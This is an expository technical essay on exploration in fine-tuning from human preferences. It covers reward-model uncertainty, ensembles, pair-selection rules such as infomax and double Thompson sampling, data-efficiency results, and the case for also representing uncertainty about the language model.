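# Representing uncertainty about both the language model and the reward model in fine-tuning from preferences

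## How fine-tuning from preferences works and what can be uncertain in it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its first training on large amounts of text. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one, and RLHF uses their choices to train the model towards responses that people tend to choose. This involves training both a reward model and the language model itself. The reward model is fitted to the recorded choices and scores responses to prompts. The language model produces the responses. Researchers call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability.

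Human choices are slow and expensive to collect, so one line of research looks for the pairs of responses that would be most informative to compare. Most of that work represents uncertainty about the reward model but keeps a single estimate of the language model. Whether it should also represent uncertainty about the language model is an open question, partly because "uncertainty about the policy" (the language model) can mean at least four things, which require different remedies.

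### One round of training

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually give different responses. Suppose one response advises the student to apologise, give a reason and name a new deadline, and the other advises them to say they were busy. A rater sees both and picks the first.

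To learn from that choice, the reward model needs a rule that turns scores into predicted choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt x, responses y and y′ and a reward function r, the probability that a rater chooses y is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

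Suppose the reward model currently scores the polite answer 1.2 and the curt one 0.2. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the rater chooses the polite answer. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability, since only the difference matters. Zeng and colleagues show that the formula holds if a rater perceives each reward plus random noise of a particular shape and picks the answer with the larger sum. The formula therefore allows for raters disagreeing with each other and for one rater choosing differently at different times.

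Updating the reward model changes its parameters to make the observed choice more probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. It is 0.31 if the rater picked the polite answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the curt one. The gradient with respect to the score difference is also about 2.7 times as large for the curt answer, because the model gave that choice a lower probability.

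The next step is to update the policy, which Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) do in a simple way in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They take a sampled response, compute the parameter change that would make it more probable, and scale that change by P − ½, where P is the updated reward model's probability that the response beats its rival. The rater's choice therefore affects the language model only through the reward model. If P is 0.75 for the polite answer, that answer gets a weight of +0.25 and the curt one gets −0.25.

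Without a brake, this step would exploit the reward model's errors and drift towards responses that score well and that people dislike. The standard objective, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, state compactly, therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

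Here π is the policy and π_ref is a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. (Asghari and colleagues penalise departure from a moving average of recent policies instead.) The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

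$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the two emails are the only possible responses and the reference policy gives the polite one a probability of 0.2. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 1, the optimal policy raises that to 0.40. With β = 0.5 it becomes 0.65, and with β = 0.1 it is almost 1. A response with probability zero under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. The formula can also be solved for the reward, so any policy with the same support as the reference has an implicit reward, the reward function for which it would be optimal.

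### Who produces the responses, and who picks the pair

In offline training, engineers sample all the responses from the initial policy, collect every choice, fit the reward model once and then optimise the policy against it. Online training repeats the round above, making small updates to both models after each batch of choices, so the next responses come from the updated policy. Asghari and colleagues also describe a periodic version, which retrains both models from their starting points every few hundred batches.

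Online training is attractive because raters soon move from comparing the original model's mediocre responses to comparing its successor's better ones. However, the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference methods as mostly reshaping what a model already does, because they remain tied to responses that the model being trained produces.

Choosing which two responses to show the rater is a separate decision. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passive exploration, which simply samples the pair from the language model, from active exploration, which chooses the pair so that the rater's answer is informative. Active exploration does not strictly require an estimate of uncertainty. Boltzmann exploration, one of the paper's methods, samples many candidates and uses a single reward model to favour those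 with high predicted reward. But responses with high predicted reward do not necessarily make an informative comparison, and to find pairs that do, an algorithm needs some estimate of how uncertain the reward model is.

### What more data could settle

*On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more data arrive, while aleatoric uncertainty is inherent noise that more data does not reduce.

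A prediction of a single label may not show whether the uncertainty comes from disagreement between people or from a lack of data. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck. A network might give each label a probability of 0.5 because people split evenly over the drawing, or because it has seen too few examples and would settle on one label after more training. The two cases differ when the network predicts two people's labels for the same drawing together. If people split evenly, all four combinations have probability 0.25. If the network lacks data, rabbit-rabbit and duck-duck each have probability 0.5 and the mixed combinations have probability 0, because the first label determines the second.

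A reward model's prediction of 0.5 for a pair of emails is ambiguous in the same way. Raters may be divided, or the model may never have seen anything like these emails. Hahami and colleagues note that an ordinary reward model, which gives a single score per response, offers no way to distinguish these cases. Most reward models are point estimates, meaning they have one set of learned parameters and no record of how uncertain those parameters are. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, the most common remedy is an ensemble of several reward models, or of several small scoring heads on one shared network, each learning separately from the raters' choices.

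In an ensemble of four, all members might predict 0.5 on one pair of responses, while on another pair two predict 0.9 and two predict 0.1. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance across members is zero for the first and 0.16 for the second. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, gives a more detailed account. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the standard decomposition, in which the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy within members plus the information that the outcome would give about which member is right. For the first pair, this is 0.693 = 0.693 + 0, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the second, it is 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368, and feedback could remove the 0.368.

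The algorithm in *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) drops any pair whose aleatoric term exceeds 0.6. It would drop the first pair and keep the second.

Disagreement within an ensemble is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Members trained on the same choices should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, but they may not differ enough. Singhal and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps each member near its own random starting weights, which preserves some of their initial variety. *RewardUQ* also found that the size and initialisation of the underlying model had the largest effect on its combined measures of accuracy and calibration, so the number of members alone is a poor guide to the quality of the estimate.

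An epistemic neural network generalises the ensemble. It takes an extra input, the epistemic index z, which the algorithm draws at random, and each value of z selects one plausible model. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes an ordinary ensemble of K networks as the special case in which z is a random whole number from 1 to K that selects the corresponding member.

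The more general form allows designs that need less computation. One is the epinet, a small network that takes the main network's internal features and z as input and adds its output to the main network's. On ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, despite having fewer parameters than two of those networks. Osband and colleagues designed the epinet to be added to any conventional network, including large pretrained ones, so it does not limit epistemic uncertainty to reward models.

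### Two ways to use the uncertainty

Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis from the posterior, the probability distribution over hypotheses given the data, and acts as if it were true. A greedy rule instead always takes the option with the best current estimate. If it underrates a good option early on, it may never try that option again, in which case its regret (the total reward lost by not acting optimally from the start) keeps growing. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is best, so it keeps trying doubtful options and drops them as evidence against them accumulates.

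Felicioni and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with the greedy rule on a content-moderation task, where a language model decided whether to publish comments and received a numerical reward for each decision. Every version of Thompson sampling they tried ended with lower regret than the greedy rule. That task had no pairwise choices. To select pairs, Dwaracherla and colleagues use double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward models from the epistemic neural network and shows the rater the candidate each one scores highest. If both score the same candidate highest, the method makes further draws.

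Infomax directly seeks informative comparisons. The algorithm samples a set of candidate responses, computes the predicted choice for every pair under many values of the epistemic index, and sends the rater the pair whose prediction varies most. With the four-member ensemble above, it would send the second pair. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax can waste questions on a response that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor, merely because its exact score is still uncertain.

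Recent methods mix the two. In *AERO*, from November 2026, the algorithm samples 20 candidates from the latest policy. A randomly drawn ensemble member then determines the first response of the pair, and the second is the candidate whose reward gap to the first varies most across members. All the epistemic uncertainty in this procedure sits in the reward ensemble, and the 20 candidates come from one policy. (Neither this work nor the two Google DeepMind studies by Dwaracherla, Asghari and their colleagues put the questions to live raters. A separate reward model stood in for them.)

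### Four meanings of "policy uncertainty"

The 20 candidates differ because they are sampled at random from one fixed policy, so their variety does not represent uncertainty about the policy. Asghari and colleagues sample each token from the five most probable ones when they gather feedback, but always take the most probable token when they evaluate a policy. The same weights thus produce varied responses in one setting and a single response in the other, with no change in what is known about the policy. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) makes the corresponding point that the entropy of a model's next-token distribution does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a model may split its probability between "Hi" and "Hello" because both are fine.

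When the language model's weights are uncertain, many sets of parameters are plausible, and each defines a different policy. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) contrasts this uncertainty with the effect of temperature, the setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution over tokens. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they keep that order at every temperature, but noise in the weights can make the third token the most likely. The paper's experiments used no human choices, only verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking an answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Spread in the weights matters only so far as it changes responses, because a rater can't distinguish two sets of parameters that produce the same text.

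A third meaning is uncertainty about which policy is best. This can exist even when the current model's weights are known exactly. In the example of the two emails, with a reference probability of 0.2 for the polite one and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the polite email a probability of 0.40 if its reward is higher by 1 and 0.08 if its reward is lower by 1. Uncertainty about the reward function therefore creates uncertainty about the best policy, and computing the optimal policy for each reward function turns a posterior over reward functions into a posterior over optimal policies. The ensemble in *AERO* provides a crude version of this. Each member votes for the candidate it scores highest, and the entropy of the votes measures doubt about which response is best, though only among the 20 that the current policy produced.

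The optimal policy is not itself such a posterior, although the closed form above looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. β sets the policy's spread, which remains even when the rewards are known exactly. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) objects on these grounds to a family of methods that treat reinforcement learning as inference, because their "posterior" over policies generally has no close relation to the probability, given the data, that an action is optimal.

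Randomizing each step separately is also no substitute for acting on one sampled hypothesis throughout. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) describes a chain of states with an uncertain reward at the far end, where each step forward carries a small penalty and the agent can leave at any point. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each of 20 steps reaches the end about once in a million attempts. An agent that samples one hypothesis and acts on it consistently gets there quickly whenever going to the end is the best choice under that hypothesis. Since a response is a long sequence of tokens, uncertainty about the best policy for a language model presumably also has to be represented over whole policies. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) works at this level, with an algorithm that starts from offline comparisons and samples from a posterior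 to choose further ones, aiming to identify the best policy.

The last uncertainty is whether the policy can produce good responses at all. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen et al., 2025) defines coverage as the probability mass that a pretrained model places on high-quality responses, and argues that coverage is both necessary and sufficient for later training to succeed. If a good response has probability 0.035, a set of 16 samples has a 43% chance of containing at least one. At 0.005 the chance falls to 8%, and at one in a million it is negligible, however the algorithm then picks a pair from the set.

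Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this with a verifiable reward that the model earned only by producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with a probability of about 3.5% learned the quotation after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. Giving partial credit for near misses could make training succeed even from negligible starting probabilities. A reward model fitted to human choices also gives graded scores, so it may behave more like the partial-credit reward, provided its scores rise as responses get closer to the good one. Poor coverage is a defect of the policy rather than a lack of knowledge, since one can know precisely that a probability is tiny. It belongs on the list because people often have it in mind when they worry about relying on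 a single language model.

Asghari and colleagues raised the open question in March 2026, after experiments that modelled uncertainty only about rewards. They listed "representing uncertainty not just about the reward model but also the language model" among possible improvements to their exploration algorithm, but did not explain why. The phrase could equally mean uncertainty about the language model's weights or uncertainty about the best policy, and a reward ensemble already represents some of the uncertainty about the best policy.

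## Exploring with uncertainty about the reward model alone

The argument for modelling only uncertainty about rewards is that engineers already have the policy but don't know people's preferences. They can compute the exact probability that the language model gives any response. A rater's choice between two responses is evidence about people's preferences. If engineers knew the reward function, it would determine the optimal policy, together with the reference policy and β. Finding that policy would then require computation but no more questions to raters. On this view, uncertainty about the best policy follows entirely from uncertainty about rewards, so it doesn't need to be represented separately.

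Theorists often frame the problem the same way. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats selecting pairs as the problem of learning a reward model from as few labels as possible. Its bound on the number of labels depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier bounds covered only the worst case.

Representing uncertainty about the reward model also takes little extra computation or memory. A reward model consists of a large network, the backbone, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers (an embedding), and a small head, which turns the embedding into a score. Adding more heads is enough to represent uncertainty. The backbone does nearly all the computation, and it runs once per response however many heads there are. Asghari and colleagues added 100 heads to a nine-billion-parameter model and increased its size by well under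 5%. Ten full copies of the policy would require storing and training ten times as many parameters.

A single head can be enough to represent uncertainty about the reward model. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) put a normal distribution over the roughly 512 parameters of one head. They set theSpread of the distribution from the curvature of the loss, so it is narrow for parameters that the data determine well. They tested this on a language model of 70 million parameters, using another model in place of the raters. After 1,400 choices, the reward model trained on actively selected pairs predicted 59.7% of held-out choices, against 56.1% with random pairs. This is modest support, because the standard deviations over three runs were 1.4 and 2.2 points respectively, and the experiment measured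 only the reward model's accuracy.

Lightweight heads depend on a good backbone. *RewardUQ* found that heads on a frozen, general-purpose language model gave worse results than methods that also tune the model's inner layers. The heads did much better on a backbone already trained as a reward model.

### Four selection rules with a frozen language model

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues published the first evidence that exploration can greatly reduce the amount of feedback needed. They kept the language model fixed. For each prompt, Gemini Nano (a small Google model) wrote 100 candidate responses, and a selection rule picked two of them. A simulated rater chose between the two, and the reward model was trained on these choices, with 32 added each round. The reward model consisted of ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's embedding as input, or just one such network for selection rules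 that don't use uncertainty.

To measure progress, the researchers took 100 candidate responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and selected the one that the learned reward model scored highest. The simulator then gave the probability that a rater would prefer this response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The four rules were passive exploration, Boltzmann exploration, infomax and double Thompson sampling. Wu and Liu (2016) devised double Thompson sampling in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* for a simpler problem, where a learner repeatedly picks two options from a fixed list and observes only which one wins. Their version also uses confidence bounds to eliminate options that are unlikely to be the winner. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), its expected regret after T rounds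 with K options grows no faster than K² log T, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds at most a roughly constant amount of regret. That guarantee does not carry over to language models, where the candidates change with every prompt and a neural network must generalise between them. Dwaracherla and colleagues also left out the elimination step.

Even so, the method worked well. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 choices to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000, and this advantage seemed to grow with the amount of data. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the tested rules that used a single reward model, but it fell well short of double Thompson sampling.

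Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, perhaps because it wasted questions, as Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest. Its selection formula may explain the waste. Infomax skips comparisons between a good response and a bad one because the outcome is predictable. But it rates two bad responses whose order is uncertain as just as informative as two good ones, and a frozen language model keeps supplying bad responses. Double Thompson sampling rarely picks two bad responses, since neither ranks highest under any plausible reward model.

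One prompt shows how the uncertainty helped. The simulator preferred response A to response B with probability 0.575. Under both Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling, the reward model at some point rated B higher. With Boltzmann exploration, it still did so after 40,000 choices. With double Thompson sampling, the range of plausible predictions for the probability that A is preferred still included values above one half, so A was not ruled out, and the reward model eventually rated it higher.

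The ensemble's advantage came from predicting several choices jointly, which is the test from the rabbit-and-duck example. It was much better at this than a single network, but only about as good at predicting individual choices. Ensembles of more than ten networks performed only marginally better than ensembles of ten.

### The 2026 algorithm step by step

In 2026, Asghari and colleagues used the same kind of uncertainty with a policy that learns as the choices arrive. They started from a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open Google model, that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) but no RLHF. They used each of their 200,000 training prompts once, in batches of 64.

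For each prompt, the current policy writes sixteen responses. The reward model, which has its own backbone, then gives each response 101 scores. One head gives the point estimate. For each of the other 100 scores, the model adds the outputs of a small prior network, whose random initial weights never change, and a small trainable network, which learns from the raters' choices.

The fixed networks are meant to keep the heads different where data are scarce. Suppose the true difference in reward between two emails is 1, and one head's prior network puts it at 0.8 while another's puts it at −0.5. Given enough choices between similar emails, the trainable parts learn to add 0.2 and 1.5, and both heads arrive at 1. Neither head has learned much about requests for sonnets, so there the differences between their prior networks remain uncorrected. The heads therefore agree where there is evidence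 and disagree elsewhere, to the extent that the trainable networks do not generalise too confidently. The 2024 study had relied on a penalty for moving away from the initial weights to get the same effect.

The algorithm then uses infomax to choose which pair of responses to show the rater, comparing the 100 heads' predictions on all 120 possible pairs of the sixteen responses.

The rule uses the variance of the choice probability, not of the rewards, so it selects pairs where the heads differ on which response would win, rather than only on the size of the reward difference. Suppose half the heads predict a reward difference of 4 between two responses and half predict 8. All of them give the same response at least a 98% chance of winning, so the variance of the probability is only about 0.00008. If instead half predict a difference of 1 and half predict −1, the probabilities are 0.73 and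 0.27 and the variance is 0.053, nearly 700 times as large.

Working with choice probabilities also removes the effect of constant shifts in the scores. Choices determine only the differences between scores, so one head can score every response three points higher than another and still predict the same probability for every choice. In the raw scores, such a shift would look like uncertainty, so the *RewardUQ* framework includes a penalty that centres each head's scores near zero.

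In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Before any training on choices, the pair of responses with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between those would provide almost no useful information.

After the simulated rater has answered all 64 questions, the algorithm updates the point estimate and its backbone. It then trains each of the 100 trainable networks on the same choices, with the backbone fixed. The uncertainty heads therefore use an embedding that is already adapting to preferences, which may avoid some of the problems that *RewardUQ* found with general-purpose backbones.

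The algorithm trains the policy last. For each prompt, it uses the pair that the rater saw and the pair with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the sixteen responses, each in both orders. It then draws sixteen responses to each of 64 further prompts and picks pairs by estimated reward alone. So with each batch of choices, the algorithm also trains the policy on many comparisons that no rater made.

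The algorithm adds a small constant ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, to each response's weight of P − ½. For example, if ε is 0.05, weights of +0.25 and −0.25 become +0.30 and −0.20. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse but reduced performance, while the nudge prevented it without that loss.

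It is less clear why such a small change helps. If the responses were plain random draws from the policy, adding the same constant to every weight would have no effect on average, since it would raise each response in proportion to how often it already appears. But the algorithm draws each token from the five most probable ones and then favours pairs with extreme scores, so the nudge probably moves some probability towards the kinds of response the algorithm samples and away from text it has never scored. This explanation is an interpretation, as Asghari and colleagues demonstrate the nudge's benefit without deriving it.

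The policy update uses the point estimate of the reward, not the ensemble. Other work uses reward uncertainty in the update to make training more cautious, because of concern about over-optimisation, in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. Hahami and colleagues show that exploration and caution can use the same distribution over rewards with opposite signs. If the plausible rewards of a response are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the optimistic version trains the policy on μ + σ²/(2β) and the pessimistic version on μ − σ²/(2β). With β = 0.5, a familiar response with mean 1.0 and variance 0.1 gets 1.1 under optimism and 0.9 under pessimism, while an odd response with mean 0.8 and variance 0.8 gets 1.6 and 0. The same beliefs can therefore push the policy towards the odd response or away from it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware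 Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply caution to GRPO, a training method that compares each response's reward with those of others sampled for the same prompt. In their example, a padded response wrongly gets 20 points, which raises the group's average to 9, so a good response with 8 points counts as below average. They address this by giving less weight to responses with uncertain rewards, but they report results only for predicting rewards, not for training a policy. An algorithm could well combine exploration and caution by asking raters about the odd response and holding back from training on it until they have answered.

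### How much data the algorithm saved

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the 2026 algorithm matched offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million choices it would match offline training on a billion, a gain of 1,000 times. That number is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate w after n choices with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

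and estimated a and b separately for each algorithm. Setting the two curves equal shows that the number of choices offline training needs grows as n to the power b₁/b₀, where b₁ belongs to the new algorithm and b₀ to offline training. To get from 200,000 matched by 20,000 to a billion matched by a million, that ratio has to be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the projected gain at a million choices would be about 230 instead of 1,000.

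The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold gain depends on a guess about the shape of two curves. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts and one choice per prompt, so a million choices is five times as many as they could test, and a billion is 5,000 times as many. Each curve also approaches a win rate of 1 for any positive b, so it cannot level off below 1. In the 2024 experiments, every learning curve appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model.

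Another limitation is that both studies used simulated raters. In each study, the simulator was built on a much larger language model and trained on real human choices, and it also judged the final win rates. It was realistically noisy. In the 2024 study, it gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time on average. But it drew its choices from the Bradley-Terry model, which the learning algorithm also assumes. Real raters may depart from that model systematically, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The savings with people could therefore be smaller, and neither study can show by how much.

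### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty

The tenfold saving in 2026 compares the complete algorithm with offline training, and the two differ in several ways. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version without the ensemble. It samples sixteen responses from the current policy, shows the rater two at random, and updates the policy in the same way, nudge included. The gap between offline training and this version reflects online updating together with the nudge and the extra high-and-low pairs. The gap between this version and the full algorithm reflects the choice of questions. (The full algorithm also has a larger head for its point estimate, but that change did not improve the other algorithms.)

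Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains, but they do not quantify either alone, so the ensemble should not be credited with the whole tenfold saving. The 2024 study isolates the effect of exploration better, because it kept the language model fixed and changed only the selection of pairs and the reward model behind it. Its own tenfold saving therefore came from exploration. However, it measured the best of 100 candidates and never trained a policy, so the size of the effect may differ when a policy is trained.

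Much of the benefit may come from updating online rather than from actively selecting pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random pairs in online training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the choices through its implicit reward and has no separate reward model. Active selection did not consistently improve win rates, and each cycle of selecting and updating took about twenty times as long. The paper's explanation is that responses from the current policy are already varied and relevant enough for the policy to learn a lot from random pairs.

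However, their selection rule did not measure epistemic uncertainty. It first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, which measures randomness in sampling. From those it took the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, where the model is most confident about which response is better. The experiments also used models of up to seven billion parameters, with reward models and language models as judges. They show that random pairs from an up-to-date policy are a strong baseline, but not whether a reward ensemble would beat it.

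### Why infomax may suit a policy that moves

Infomax performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024, yet Asghari and colleagues built their algorithm on it two years later. They do not explain the change, but one plausible reason is that the policy is now updated during learning, whereas a frozen model would keep proposing the same poor responses. When raters reject a certain kind of response, the policy learns to produce it less often, so infomax has fewer chances to select it again. Infomax considers only how informative a comparison is, but it would then tend to find informative comparisons among responses the policy is still likely to produce.

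Another possible reason is that the 2024 study and the 2026 algorithm use the reward model differently. In the 2024 study it was used to pick the best of 100 candidates, so errors in ranking mediocre ones did not affect the result. In the 2026 algorithm it is also used to identify the worst of sixteen and to estimate the probability that one response beats another, which determines the size of every update. Infomax may suit this task better because it spreads its questions over the whole range of quality.

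Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both explanations in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected responses from a fixed pool of 30 language models, used an ensemble of reward heads to select pairs, and had a large language model judge them. They used the resulting data to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model for some of the rules. The fine-tuning score is an average over four benchmarks (mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference), and the other column gives scores on a benchmark for reward models.

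| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pair | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |

Infomax did much better than double Thompson sampling for training a reward model, even though the pool of responses never changed. A changing policy therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the result better fits the idea that infomax produces a reward model that is accurate over a wider range. However, infomax did only about as well as random selection, since Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 in these results as insignificant.

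For fine-tuning, both infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than picking pairs at random. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling often compared two strong responses, which leaves DPO with little contrast to learn from. Their rule, double reverse Thompson sampling, draws two reward models and takes the best response under one and the worst under the other. It did far better with the same kind of ensemble, so reward uncertainty was useful here only when the selection rule suited the training method.

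This may also help to explain the success of the 2026 algorithm. In DPO, the policy learns from the same pair that the judge labels, so that pair has to be informative and show a clear contrast. Asghari and colleagues separate labeling from policy training. Infomax chooses the pair that the rater labels, and the reward model then supplies pairs of high- and low-scoring responses for training the policy. Running double Thompson sampling inside the same online algorithm would test this explanation directly, but none of the four algorithms they compared did so.

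## Why a single language model can limit what feedback teaches

Every selection rule described so far picks from a handful of responses that one policy has already written. If a good response is not among them, raters never see it, however well the algorithm represents uncertainty about rewards. The case for also representing uncertainty about the language model starts from this limit. It has four premises:

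- Raters can compare only responses that a policy has produced.
- The policy's probabilities determine which responses those are.
- A point estimate of the policy can give a good response almost no probability, although other policies that fit the data equally well would give it much more.
- Uncertainty about rewards doesn't correct this, because it only affects the choice among responses that already exist.

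If all four premises hold, sampling from several plausible policies would show raters responses they would otherwise almost never see. The first two premises describe how the algorithms work. The third, about point estimates, is an empirical claim, and the argument depends mostly on it. The fourth is true of rules that select pairs but not of every use of reward uncertainty, since an algorithm can also train the policy towards responses whose reward is uncertain.

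The limit matters most for ambitious uses of feedback. Dwaracherla and colleagues imagine a model that generates millions or billions of ideas, including an ingenious one that enough human feedback could identify. If such an idea has a probability of one in a million, sampling 100 candidates per prompt, as in their experiments, would produce it for about one in 10,000 prompts.

### Ten policies and one excellent response

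Suppose the policy has a 0.001 probability of producing an excellent answer to the student's question about the late assignment. The probability that sixteen samples include such an answer is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. If the algorithm showed the rater only two random samples, the rater would have a 0.2% chance of seeing one. A selection rule that always picked an excellent answer when the sixteen samples included one could raise that chance to at most 1.6%.

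Now suppose ten policies fit the data about equally well, but nine of them give the answer a probability of 0.001 and the tenth gives it 0.1. The result depends on how often the algorithm switches between policies.

| How the algorithm samples | Chance that sixteen responses include the excellent one |
| --- | --- |
| One policy, with probability 0.001 | 1.6% |
| One of the ten, drawn once and used for all sixteen | 9.6% |
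| One of the ten, drawn afresh for each response | 16.1% |

When the algorithm draws one policy for all sixteen responses, it picks the tenth policy only one time in ten. When it does pick that policy, it has an 81% chance of producing the answer at least once, but it often produces the answer more than once, and the repeats are wasted. Drawing a new policy for each response spreads the same expected number of copies over more prompts.

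Switching policies within a response would be a mistake, as it was for the agent that tossed a coin at every step. Suppose the excellent answer depends on three successive choices of wording, each with probability 0.1 under nine policies and 0.46 under the tenth. If the algorithm draws a new policy for each choice, the average probability per choice is 0.136, and the whole answer has a probability of about 0.0025. Sixteen samples then include it only 4% of the time. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) describes posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, which applies Thompson sampling to a whole episode at a time. If each response counts as an episode, the algorithm draws one policy per response.

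The size of the gain depends heavily on the tenth policy. If it gave the answer a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, sixteen samples would include the answer only 3% of the time. If all ten policies gave it 0.001, the chance would be 1.6%. If all ten gave it zero, it would never appear, however much the policies disagreed about other responses.

The 16.1% also depends only on the average probability across the ten policies, 0.0109, so a single policy trained to match that average would do exactly as well. The example therefore supports accounting for uncertainty about the policy, but not necessarily keeping ten policies. Reward uncertainty still matters because the algorithm has to pick the excellent answer out of the sixteen, and infomax won't pick it if every head of the reward model confidently predicts that it would lose.

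### How a point estimate can miss what the data allow

Before any feedback, a language model learns by imitation, which makes the text in its training examples more probable. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that in this kind of learning, a point estimate can rule out things the demonstrator would do. In the paper's simplest setting, the learner copies the frequencies it has observed. Suppose there are four kinds of reply to an email, and eight examples contain six of the first kind, two of the second and none of the others. The copied policy gives the four kinds probabilities of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

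But eight examples are weak evidence that the demonstrator never uses the last two kinds. If every policy is equally plausible beforehand, averaging over the posterior amounts to adding one to each count before normalizing, which gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.08. With 800 examples in the same proportions, the two unseen kinds would fall to about 0.001 each. The posterior average is therefore broader than the copied policy where examples are scarce and close to it where they are plentiful.

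Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere is a poor substitute because, as Wagenmaker and colleagues show, it also disrupts behaviour in situations where the learner has little uncertainty, so the noise has to be very small to preserve performance. Mixing in some of the posterior average instead keeps the copied policy's performance guarantee while giving a reasonable probability to every action the demonstrator takes.

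The proof that copying fails covers only small datasets. It uses a constructed problem in which, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy limited to the copied actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's reward. For ε = 0.001, that threshold is 50 demonstrations. A language model trains on far more text, though it may have seen few examples that resemble an unusual prompt.

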